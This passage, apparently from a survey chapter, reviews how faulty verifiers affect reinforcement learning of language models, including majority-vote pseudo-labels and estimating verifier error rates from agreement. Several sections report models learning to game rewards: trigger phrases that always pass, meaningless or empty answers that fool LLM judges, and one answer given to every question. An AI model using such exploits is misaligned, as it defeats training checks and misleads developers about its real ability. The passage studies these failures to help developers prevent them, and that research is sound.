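S_t is the set of sampled answers with the property, and |S_t| is the number of answers in that set. A*(y) is the advantage that answer y would get from an error-free verifier. C(t) is positive if answers with the property tend to be better than the model's other answers to the same questions, and negative if they tend to be worse.

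If four of eight answers to a question are correct, true verdicts give each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in three correct answers and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, or −0.5 if those counts are reversed.

The researchers tested 51 phrases, each three tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They did a separate training run for each phrase, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing it. Before training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's answers. The table shows four of these runs.

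| What the phrase usually accompanies | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the first two numbers | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| Adding to a running total | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| Announcing a check | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| Repeating the instructions | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy plateaued. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse if they were common and to fade away if they were rare. The last two rows have almost the same conditional advantage but opposite results.

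The outcome may depend on whether correct answers or answers with the phrase spread first. Both earn the same reward, so both initially become more common. If the phrase starts out common, it can spread to nearly every answer before the model learns the arithmetic, and the rewards then no longer favour correct answers. If it is rare and accompanies mistakes, correct answers without it spread first.

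Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because calculating it requires true verdicts. These runs were also short, at most 300 steps each, and a time limit ended 18 of them early.

The effect of a verifier error also depends on the starting model. The rule that severely harmed Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never mentioned the programming language during training. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, that model's accuracy collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, probably because it could already get close to the right value.

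The damage also depends on how often the verifier makes the mistake. When it accepted answers naming the programming language only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy began to fall, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the error at all. The three-answer example suggests that this is because a trigger that works 80% of the time earns less reward on average than a correct answer that always passes.

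**A narrower error region can do more harm than a wider one.** The rule for approximate answers accepted values on both sides of the true one. Egashira and colleagues then halved this region by accepting only errors above the true value or only errors below it. The new verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but accuracy ended up lower, especially for OLMo.

One-sided verifier errors may push the model towards over- or underestimating. Suppose the true value is 100 and the model's random errors spread its answers evenly within 5 of the value it aims for. A verifier that accepts 90 to 110 accepts every answer when the model aims for 100, so the model gains nothing by aiming for another value. A verifier that accepts 100 to 110 rejects half of those answers, but accepts all of the model's answers if it aims for 105. The one-sided verifier nevertheless has a higher J and a lower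 initial false positive rate.

### Occasional access to a true checker

Training longer does not reliably fix a plateau or a collapse, because the verifier keeps giving faulty rewards. Egashira and colleagues therefore tried using the error-free verifier at regular intervals and the faulty one at all other steps.

When one step in ten was error-free, the errors that had caused a plateau mostly delayed improvement instead. The error that had caused a collapse still led to a decline, though a slower one, and preventing the decline required every second step to be error-free.

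In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted nearly every answer. Because its verdicts no longer distinguished between answers, nearly all further learning came from the error-free steps. If one step in ten is error-free, a 500-step run has only 50 of them.

This makes the remedy harder to apply than it sounds. Arithmetic has a true checker that is easy to run, but developers usually turn to a faulty verifier because a true one is expensive or doesn't exist. They also have to anticipate a collapse, because one true check every ten steps is too few to stop it, and the faulty verifier's rewards are high while it happens.

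### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the errors by hand and that real verifiers can have several interacting faults. A model might never find the faults of a real verifier, or might find worse ones. Training runs with ordinary verifiers are the best way to find out, but the evidence from them is mixed.

Huang and colleagues measured how many correct answers matching programs reject, and also used such a program to train Qwen2.5-7B. In some runs, a small language-model judge with access to the answer key rechecked the answers the program rejected. They tried this judge before and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. On a fixed set of rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

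The table gives benchmark scores, in percent, after training on two mathematics datasets and one science dataset. General-verifier is another small judge that its developers fine-tuned for this task.

| Verifier in training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Matcher alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Matcher and original judge | 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
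| Matcher and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Matcher and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original one, but training with it produced a worse model. On DeepScaleR, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps, but the share of the same model's answers that GPT-4o judged correct did not, and it later fell steeply. The model had learned to produce certain answers that the judge accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The table understates the damage because it reports each run's best checkpoint, which came before the collapse. On the science questions, the two measures began to diverge after about 200 steps, and even the best checkpoint scored below the untrained model.

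Accuracy on a fixed test did not predict this failure because the test contained only genuine attempts to solve the problems. Almost none of those attempts were meaningless, so accepting meaningless answers barely lowered the judge's accuracy. In training, the model could produce any number of them.

The matcher alone was not exploited, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts. But it rejected some correct answers, and on DeepScaleR the model trained with it scored 2.3 points lower than the one trained with the original judge. Further training didn't close that gap. On the science questions, where the matcher recognised only 47% of correct answers, the model trained with it scored 3.6 points lower than the one trained with general-verifier.

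The results for general-verifier show that fine-tuning doesn't always make a judge unsafe. The original judge wasn't secure either. When Huang and colleagues tested it with deliberately meaningless answers, its acceptance rate was above 20% for some types. They suspect that Qwen2.5-7B wasn't capable enough to find this weakness. If so, a stronger model might find it. Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning resisted these answers much better. In a training run with one of them, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

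These runs also qualify the finding that rare triggers fade if they accompany mistakes. Meaningless answers must have been very rare at the start and were always wrong, but the model still learned to produce them. The phrase experiments stopped at 300 steps, so they would have missed an exploit that appears at step 450.

Other judges have failed in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten otherwise identical training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model began submitting empty answers, which became fixed behaviour within about 170 steps. Retraining the judge on the answers it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but another search found new inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. A judge that works throughout one training run may therefore still have faults that another run would expose.

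### Leaky unit tests

Unit tests can produce systematic false positives, because a wrong program that passes a task's tests will pass them every time. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's mathematics and programming models, describes serious harm from weak tests. When the developers added problems whose tests let some wrong programs through, accuracy on separate problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect that the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to write programs that were too slow. But the added problems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false positives. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning produces better models when the tests catch subtle bugs.

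*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* finds that changing only the tests had almost no effect. It compares training runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks with two sets of tests, using five runs of 400 steps for each set. One set was the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task.

The original tests raised the average training reward by 8.37 points, but the resulting models scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new tasks graded with the extra tests (90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower). The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the model wasn't learning to exploit the weak tests. This share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although the data for one of them were too noisy to rule out a moderate rise.

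The untrained models already made the same mistakes on most of the tasks where weak tests rewarded wrong programs. On the task that produced the most wrong programs, all 55 confirmed as wrong were different from one another. So the weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected, but they didn't teach the models new ones.

The planted errors suggest why this was harmless. A word that the verifier always accepts works on every question, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next. A gap in one task's tests helps only on that task, and a correct program earns the same reward as a wrong one that passes. This corresponds to the version of the three-answer example in which the verifier accepts every correct answer and A persists without taking over. But ignoring unusual cases could earn rewards on many tasks with weak tests, which would fit the drop that *AceReason-Nemotron*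 describes.

The reassuring result comes only from short tasks and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Training on either set of tests raised scores on new tasks by only about two points, and the interval allows a loss of 0.74 points, roughly a third of that gain. Larger models with more to learn, or more ability to find shortcuts, might behave differently.

A developer can find most of the weak tests before training begins. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed a second, stricter set. Tasks with higher counts also tended to have more wrongly rewarded programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of those wrong rewards. This check requires the stricter tests, and there is usually no equivalent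 for a judge of open-ended answers.

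## Using the model's majority answer as the label

A developer who has no answer key, unit tests or judge can still compute rewards by treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct. This answer is called a pseudo-label because no trusted source has confirmed it. The model's own answers supply the labels used to grade it.

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. It trains a model on the questions of the test itself, without their answers:

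1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers, and the updated model votes again in the next round.

The table gives pass@1, in percent, before and after training. Each benchmark had its own training run.

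| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to the results of a run trained on the true answers to the same questions. It also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

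Some of these gains probably have little to do with the labels. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of MATH-500 problems at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 22% at the hardest. If weak mathematics were the main problem, it would have done much better on the easiest problems. Training on the easiest level alone raised accuracy there to 71% and cut the average response from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072. Before training, the model may often have kept writing without reaching a clear final answer, and rewarding agreement with the majority answer discourages this even if that answer is wrong.

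### How wrong labels can produce mostly correct rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and the model's ten answers are 7, 7, 12 and seven other wrong numbers, all different. The pseudo-label is 7, the most common answer. Both 7s wrongly receive a positive reward, and the 12 wrongly receives 0. The other seven answers correctly receive 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct although the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit".

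The same reasoning explains the measured figures. A correct label makes every reward correct, so the 37% of questions with correct labels contribute 37 of the 92 percentage points of reward accuracy. The other 63% of questions contribute the remaining 55 points, so about 87% of their rewards were correct. On those questions, the pseudo-label and the true answer together must have made up only about 13% of the model's answers. The model's answers were scattered, with the most common one making up 16.6% of them on average.

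This protection disappears as the answers converge. The table follows ten answers to a question with a wrong pseudo-label.

| Copies of the pseudo-label | Correct answers | Other wrong answers | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 of 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 of 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Once the model's answers to each question all agree, the share of correct rewards equals the share of correct labels. In the AIME run, the share of correct rewards stayed above 75%, while the share of correct labels rarely exceeded 50%.

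Tests with few possible answers offer less protection from the start, since the most common answer to a four-option question always gets at least a quarter of the votes. This may partly explain the small gains on GPQA, although a model that lacks the necessary knowledge would also gain little.

The 92% is also not far above what a useless verifier would score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with a pass@1 of 12.9%, so a program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. Lucky hits make the rewards look accurate without showing the model which answer is right. In the example with ten answers, the only positive rewards go to the 7s, which are wrong. GRPO gives each 7 an advantage of +2 and every other answer, including the correct one, −0.5. The true positive rate is 0 and the false positive rate is 2/9, so J is −0.22 and training on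 this question favours the wrong answer.

### Why the most common answer takes over

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Let m be that answer's probability, and let s be the sum of the squared probabilities of all the other answers. Applied to majority voting, their equations give

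dm/dt = m² × [(1 − m)² + s]

The right-hand side is positive for every m between 0 and 1, so m keeps rising. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, training eventually eliminates the correct one.

The proof assumes that each answer's probability can change independently, so training on one question has no effect on another. It also assumes that the penalty for departing from the original model is too weak to matter, and that training proceeds in tiny steps without random variation. Finally, it assumes that the vote identifies the model's most probable answer, which a vote over a small sample may fail to do.

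He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar result that includes the penalty. They show that the best possible update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable, so the direction of the change is partly an assumption of the theorem.

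They also trained a model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using a related reward based on the model's confidence instead of a majority vote. The model's most probable solution changed from wrong to correct on two problems and from correct to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

The formula may also explain why training helps at first. If the remaining answers are widely scattered, an answer with probability 0.5 gains probability almost eight times as fast as one with probability 0.1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this ratio to just under five. Answers with large majorities are usually more reliable than those with small ones, so the early updates mostly strengthen correct answers.

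If training on one question didn't affect answers to others, accuracy would end up at the share of questions that the original majority answered correctly. Runs have finished both above and below this level. Zuo and colleagues report that after training on AMC, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate than a vote over 16 of the untrained model's answers. Training on some questions had presumably helped with others, which then received better labels. However, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for the same model and benchmark in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They report 49.4% accuracy for a vote over 16 of the untrained model's answers and 48.9% for single answers after training. Different sampling settings may explain the conflict, but the size of the improvement over voting remains uncertain.

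### Early gains and later collapse

Longer training on larger sets of questions can push accuracy far below its peak. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Its peak accuracy was about twice the untrained model's in all three cases. After training on past AIME problems or on MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, the peak matched the one reached by training on true labels, within statistical uncertainty.

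The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. Training on majority answers at first raised accuracy as fast as training on true labels, but accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Training on true labels kept improving accuracy gradually. The model trained on majority answers peaked at only about 75% of the final performance of the one trained on true labels. Training on majority answers for more than two passes through MATH also led to a collapse.

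After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. If all 32 answers to a question agree, they all earn the full reward, so a model can maximise its reward by giving the same answer to every question. This shortcut resembles the words that always passed a faulty verifier in the arithmetic experiments. The collapse goes further than the result Zhang and colleagues proved, in which the model's answers to each question converge on the most common one for that question.

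He et al. saw the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Majority-vote rewards initially matched or beat true labels on three benchmarks. Later, the average reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell. The researchers then varied four training settings, including the number of samples and penalty strength, across five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence. Nearly every combination eventually deteriorated, and the most stable lasted about 1,000 steps.

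One paper proposes using the number of training steps before a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true labels. Seven models took between 34 and 383 steps to collapse, and those that collapsed later generally gained more. The paper describes this test as label-free, but it defines collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct, which a developer can determine only with the true answers. A sudden jump in the reward might serve as a substitute, since it coincided with the fall in accuracy in the runs by Shafayat and colleagues.

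### Why small test sets are safer

He and colleagues varied the number of DAPO training problems from 32 to 16,384 and trained for 600 steps each time. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. Three repetitions at 32 problems and three at 512, with different random seeds, gave the same outcomes. In a separate run on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024.

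This is partly because of how training computes advantages. With only a few questions, the model soon gives the same answer to each of them every time, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. With a large set, the model's answers to some questions still disagree, so training continues to favour agreement, which pushes the model further towards giving one answer to every question. He and colleagues also found that the model's output probabilities moved about twice as far from the original ones with 512 problems as with 32.

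This makes test-time training safer than training on a large collection, but the labels can still be wrong. In one run on 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong at the start, yet the model still improved on AIME 2024. The improvement can't have come from learning the correct answers to those problems. It is consistent with the earlier finding that even random rewards can improve some Qwen models by reinforcing useful behaviors they already have.

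The safe size of a training set also depends on how long training lasts. MATH-500 has almost as many problems as the smallest set on which training collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes through it. The run that collapsed made more than 37 passes through its 512 problems.

### Slowing the collapse or removing its cause

Training on easier questions gives the model less incentive to abandon real problem-solving. To select such questions without labels, Shafayat and colleagues kept the one-third of DAPO on which the model's answers agreed most. Training on this subset remained stable for three passes, or roughly 1,090 steps, and reached about the same accuracy as training on all of DAPO with true labels. With majority answers as labels on the full set, accuracy had peaked after 400 to 600 steps. The reward on the subset was still agreement, so a collapse could have come later,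 and the researchers describe the effect mainly as a delay.

Fixing the labels before training removes the reward for merely agreeing with itself. A model that gives the same answer to every question is rewarded only where that answer matches the stored label. In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues recorded the model's majority answer to each question before training and used those answers as labels throughout. Accuracy reached about the same level as with repeated voting, and training was much more stable.

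Frozen labels contain no more information about the correct answers than the original votes did. Where the untrained model's majority was wrong, every later round rewards the same mistake. Freezing the labels prevents the model from corrupting them. It also prevents later votes from improving them, although this did little harm in this experiment. A small set of true labels, by contrast, can show when accuracy has peaked, so that the developer stops training in time.

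Other methods try to get more out of the model's own answers:

- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting amplifies noise when agreement is weak. Its method rewards an answer only if agreement meets a strict standard, and also marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search.
- *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single label discards whatever information the less common answers contain.
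- *Beyond Majority Voting* has the model summarise one solution for each distinct final answer and then choose the most plausible, so a rare correct answer can win.

The last method draws on the model's ability to check solutions, which voting does not use, but it has the usual weaknesses of a model judging its own answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal account of when a model's own pseudo-labels are reliable.

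### Adding evidence from outside the model

Liao and colleagues gave more weight in the vote to solutions confirmed by running code. A small coding model rewrites each solution's calculations in Python, and an interpreter runs the code. If the output matches the solution's final answer, that answer counts as several votes, typically five. Otherwise it counts as one.

Suppose four of a model's ten answers are the same wrong number, two are correct, and the other four are all different. A plain vote picks the wrong number. Now suppose a program checks the answers, and each one it confirms counts as five votes instead of one. If it confirms only the two correct answers, the correct answer wins, ten votes to four. If it also confirms one copy of the wrong number, the correct answer still wins, ten to eight. If it confirms two copies, the wrong number wins, twelve to ten.

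The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the largest gain.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 7.7 | 28.6 | 32.7 |
| Untrained, vote over 16 | 19.2 | 49.4 | 65.0 |
| Untrained, tool-checked vote over 16 | 20.8 | 51.5 | 65.5 |
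| Trained on votes, one answer | 15.8 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| Trained on tool-checked votes, one answer | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 |

On AIME and AMC, the model trained on tool-checked votes was about as accurate with a single answer as the untrained model was with a tool-checked vote, so the main benefit of training there was needing only one answer per question. The five-point gain over TTRL on AIME is equivalent to 1.5 of its 30 problems.

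Much of that gain also depended on the separate coding model. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote the checking code itself, its AIME score was 16.7%, less than one point above TTRL. The two other models tested this way, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, kept nearly all of their gains of about four points.

The coding model's verdicts were only about 73% accurate, so counting them as extra votes worked better than discarding every unconfirmed answer. With a much weaker coding model, the labels became less stable than those from a plain vote. The check can catch arithmetic errors, but it can miss errors in reasoning because the code follows the solution's reasoning. If the solution uses the wrong formula, code that translates it faithfully produces the same wrong answer and confirms it.

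Checking answers against the question itself avoids this problem. Liao and colleagues also tested two-person Knights and Knaves puzzles, using a logic solver to check proposed solutions against the puzzle's statements. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5% with the solver, whereas training on plain votes lowered it to 48.6%. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong answers often coincide and correct guesses are rare. The solver had more errors to correct than the Python check did, and it provided better evidence.

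A model can sometimes do this kind of check itself. He et al. used Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a suitable expression is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. They trained two small Qwen3 models with a reward based on the model's own verdicts. For both, the share of correct rewards dipped after about 200 steps, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The reward still comes only from the model, but the model checks each answer against the target number, which a majority vote doesn't do. The runs lasted at most about 600 steps, so they don't rule out a later collapse.

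Formal proofs are a stricter test. JURY-RL, a training method from 2025, uses a vote to propose an answer, but rewards responses that match it only if Lean accepts a proof that it is correct. On average, models trained this way performed as well as those trained with ground-truth rewards. The proof requirement removes most false positives, provided the formal statement expresses the original question. But Lean checks only the answer that won the vote, so if that answer is wrong, a failed proof doesn't identify the right one.

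## Estimating verifier error rates from agreement

A developer needs a verifier's true and false positive rates to calculate the precision of accepted answers, the limit on repeated sampling, or the effect of noise on training. Measuring these rates directly requires answers labelled correct or wrong. But if several verifiers judge the same unlabelled answers and make independent mistakes, the developer can estimate the rates from how often the verifiers agree.

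Agreement between verifiers can be used to estimate their error rates because verifiers with independent mistakes agree mostly when they are right. Suppose one verifier judges 90% of answers correctly and another 80%. They are both right on 72% of answers and both wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. If the second verifier were right only 60% of the time, they would agree on 58%. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the true answers.

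### From patient records to covariances

The idea comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated each observer's error rates from patient records that contained errors, without knowing the patients' true responses. They used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts with a guess at the true responses, often the majority opinion, and estimates how often each observer departs from it. The algorithm then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

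Each round makes the observed responses more probable under the model, but the process can settle on a local optimum. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, note that this can happen when the process starts from the majority opinion. They ranked classifiers by accuracy more directly, using the covariances between them. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extended the method to estimate each classifier's error rates.

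### The covariance of two verifiers

A verifier's verdict counts as +1 if it accepts an answer and −1 if it rejects it. The average verdict is 2 × TPR − 1 on correct answers and 2 × FPR − 1 on wrong ones, a difference of 2J, where J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. If half the answers are correct, the overall average is halfway between these two, so the average verdict is J above it on correct answers and J below it on wrong ones.

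The covariance of two verifiers is the average product of their deviations from their own overall averages. Under conditional independence, once an answer's correctness is fixed, one verifier's verdict tells nothing about the other's, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. That is J₁ × J₂ for correct answers and (−J₁) × (−J₂) for wrong ones, which is the same number. Therefore

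covariance of verifiers 1 and 2 = J₁ × J₂ = (2π₁ − 1) × (2π₂ − 1)

Here π is a verifier's balanced accuracy, (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, so J = 2π − 1.

Suppose three verifiers have covariances of 0.48 (first and second), 0.32 (first and third) and 0.24 (second and third). Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the last leaves only the first verifier's index:

J₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

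So J₁ is 0.8, J₂ is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, and J₃ is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The balanced accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

### Why three verifiers, and why most must beat chance

Two verifiers aren't enough because their covariance gives one equation with two unknowns. A covariance of 0.48 fits balanced accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 0.98 and 0.75. A third verifier adds one unknown and two equations. It must perform better or worse than chance, because if J₃ is zero, both its covariances are zero and only the equation for the first two verifiers is useful.

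With more verifiers, the covariance of each pair must still be the product of two numbers, one for each verifier. The table of covariances is therefore a rank-one matrix, except on its diagonal. Parisi and colleagues estimate all the numbers together from the table's leading eigenvector and rank the verifiers by its entries.

Reversing every verifier's verdicts leaves the covariances unchanged. Values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 for J give the same three products, so verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would have the same covariances as the good ones. Jaffe and colleagues therefore assume that more than half of the classifiers beat chance. A single verifier that is worse than chance is easy to spot because its covariances with the better ones are negative.

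The method also needs many answers. If two verifiers each accept half of the answers and their covariance is 0.24, a formula from Parisi and colleagues gives a standard error of about 0.1 for a covariance estimated from 100 answers. If the estimate were 0.14 and the other two covariances were exact, the first verifier's balanced accuracy would come out at an impossible 102%. With 10,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.01, and an estimate of 0.23 would put the balanced accuracy at 91% instead of 90%.

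### Recovering the share of correct answers

A model's answers are rarely half correct and half wrong. Let b be the class imbalance, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so b = 2p − 1. If most answers are correct, the overall average verdict lies closer to the average for correct answers. The verdicts then deviate by (1 − b)J on correct answers and by −(1 + b)J on wrong ones. Averaging the products as before gives

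covariance of verifiers 1 and 2 = (1 − b²) × J₁ × J₂

The covariances alone can't separate b from the verifiers' quality, because imbalance shrinks them all by the same factor. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also use the third-order moment, which is the average product of three verifiers' deviations. It requires conditional independence among three verifiers at a time:

third-order moment of verifiers 1, 2 and 3 = −2b × (1 − b²) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃

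Its sign depends on which kind of answer is rarer. When 80% of answers are correct, the wrong ones produce negative deviations four times as large as the positive deviations from the correct ones. The product of three negative deviations is also negative.

Take the same three verifiers on answers of which 80% are correct, so that b = 0.6. The covariances are now 0.3072, 0.2048 and 0.1536, and the third-order moment is −0.147456. A developer who sees only these four numbers can work backwards:

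1. Solving the covariances as before gives v = 0.64, 0.48 and 0.32 for the three verifiers. Each v equals √(1 − b²) × J.
2. Dividing the third-order moment by the product of the three values of v gives α = −1.5.
3. The formula b = −α / √(4 + α²) gives 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, so 80% of the answers are correct.
4. Dividing each v by √(1 − b²), which is 0.8, recovers J = 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

Reversing the signs of b and of every J leaves all these moments unchanged, so the assumption that most verifiers beat chance is still necessary.

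The remaining step splits J into two error rates. On correct answers, a verifier's average verdict is 2 × TPR − 1, which must equal its overall average μ plus the deviation (1 − b)J. On wrong answers, it is 1 − 2 × TNR, where TNR is the true negative rate, or specificity, and this must equal μ − (1 + b)J. Solving the two equations and writing J in terms of v gives

TPR = ½ × (1 + μ + v × √((1 − b)/(1 + b)))

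TNR = ½ × (1 − μ + v × √((1 + b)/(1 − b)))

These formulas match the ones Jaffe and colleagues prove. Lee and colleagues build on that work in the FUSE paper, but they print the first square root in both lines, which appears to be a misprint. Suppose the second verifier accepts 78% of all answers, so that μ = 0.56. With v = 0.48 and b = 0.6, the correct formulas give a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, the same rates as the verifier with a false positive rate of 0.3 in the earlier examples. The misprinted formula would give a TNR of 0.34.

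The developer can now use the precision formula without any labels. With p = 0.8, 92% of the answers this verifier accepts are correct.

Three verifiers give exactly enough information for this. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the frequencies of those combinations contain seven independent numbers, which matches the seven unknowns: two error rates per verifier and b. No information is left over to test whether the verifiers are independent. Four verifiers give 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the extra numbers can expose some violations of independence.

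Jaffe and colleagues give a second way to find b. For each candidate value, the formulas determine all the error rates, so a program can calculate the probability of the observed verdicts. The program then keeps the value that makes those verdicts most probable. In their tests, this method worked at least as well as using the third-order moments.

### Combining the verdicts

Estimated error rates also show how much weight to give each verifier. Suppose three verifiers are right on 95%, 80% and 70% of both correct and wrong answers, and half the answers are correct. The first accepts an answer and the other two reject it. The first verdict multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 19, the second by 1/4 and the third by 3/7. The odds become about 2 to 1, so the answer is probably correct, even though a majority vote would reject it.

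Parisi and colleagues weight each verdict by an estimate proportional to the verifier's J, which approximates the best weighting when all verifiers are close to chance. Here the verdict to accept has weight 0.9 and the verdicts to reject have weights 0.6 and 0.4, which total 1.0, so their rule also rejects the answer. Jaffe and colleagues instead put the estimated error rates into the exact formula, which gives a highly accurate verifier the full weight its accuracy warrants.

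Multiplying the odds that an answer is correct by a factor for each verifier requires the verifiers to be jointly conditionally independent, which is a stronger assumption than independence among pairs or threes. If ten verifiers each triple the odds, multiplying raises the odds 59,049-fold, even if all ten accepted the answer because of the same mistake.

### Weaver

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* applies these ideas to language models. Its method, Weaver, combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges to pick one of 100 answers to a question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that fitting the verifiers' weights in the usual way takes many labels, so Weaver uses labels for only a few quantities and estimates the rest from agreement among the verifiers.

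In its probability model, each answer is correct with probability p. Verifier k accepts a correct answer with probability TPR_k and a wrong one with probability FPR_k, independently of the other verifiers. This independence assumption reduces the number of probabilities needed to fully describe 33 verifiers' joint verdicts on correct answers from more than eight billion to 33, and does the same for wrong answers.

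Weaver finds these numbers by matching the model to the observed verdicts. For two verifiers i and j, the model implies

P(both accept) = p × TPR_i × TPR_j + (1 − p) × FPR_i × FPR_j

Similar equations cover the other combinations of verdicts and each verifier's overall acceptance rate. Weaver adjusts the error rates until the two sides of all the equations match as closely as possible. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct and returns the answer with the highest probability.

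Weaver uses only the verdicts of single verifiers and pairs of verifiers, which aren't enough to determine p. It therefore estimates p from a small labelled set, normally 1% of the test questions, or about five to ten questions. It also uses these labels to set the threshold that turns a reward model's score into an accept-or-reject verdict.

Weaver also discards verifiers that give nearly everything the same verdict, because they add noise and little information. The rule depends on p:

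- If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it drops verifiers whose acceptance rate is outside that range.
- If fewer than 20% are correct, it drops those that accept more than 80%.
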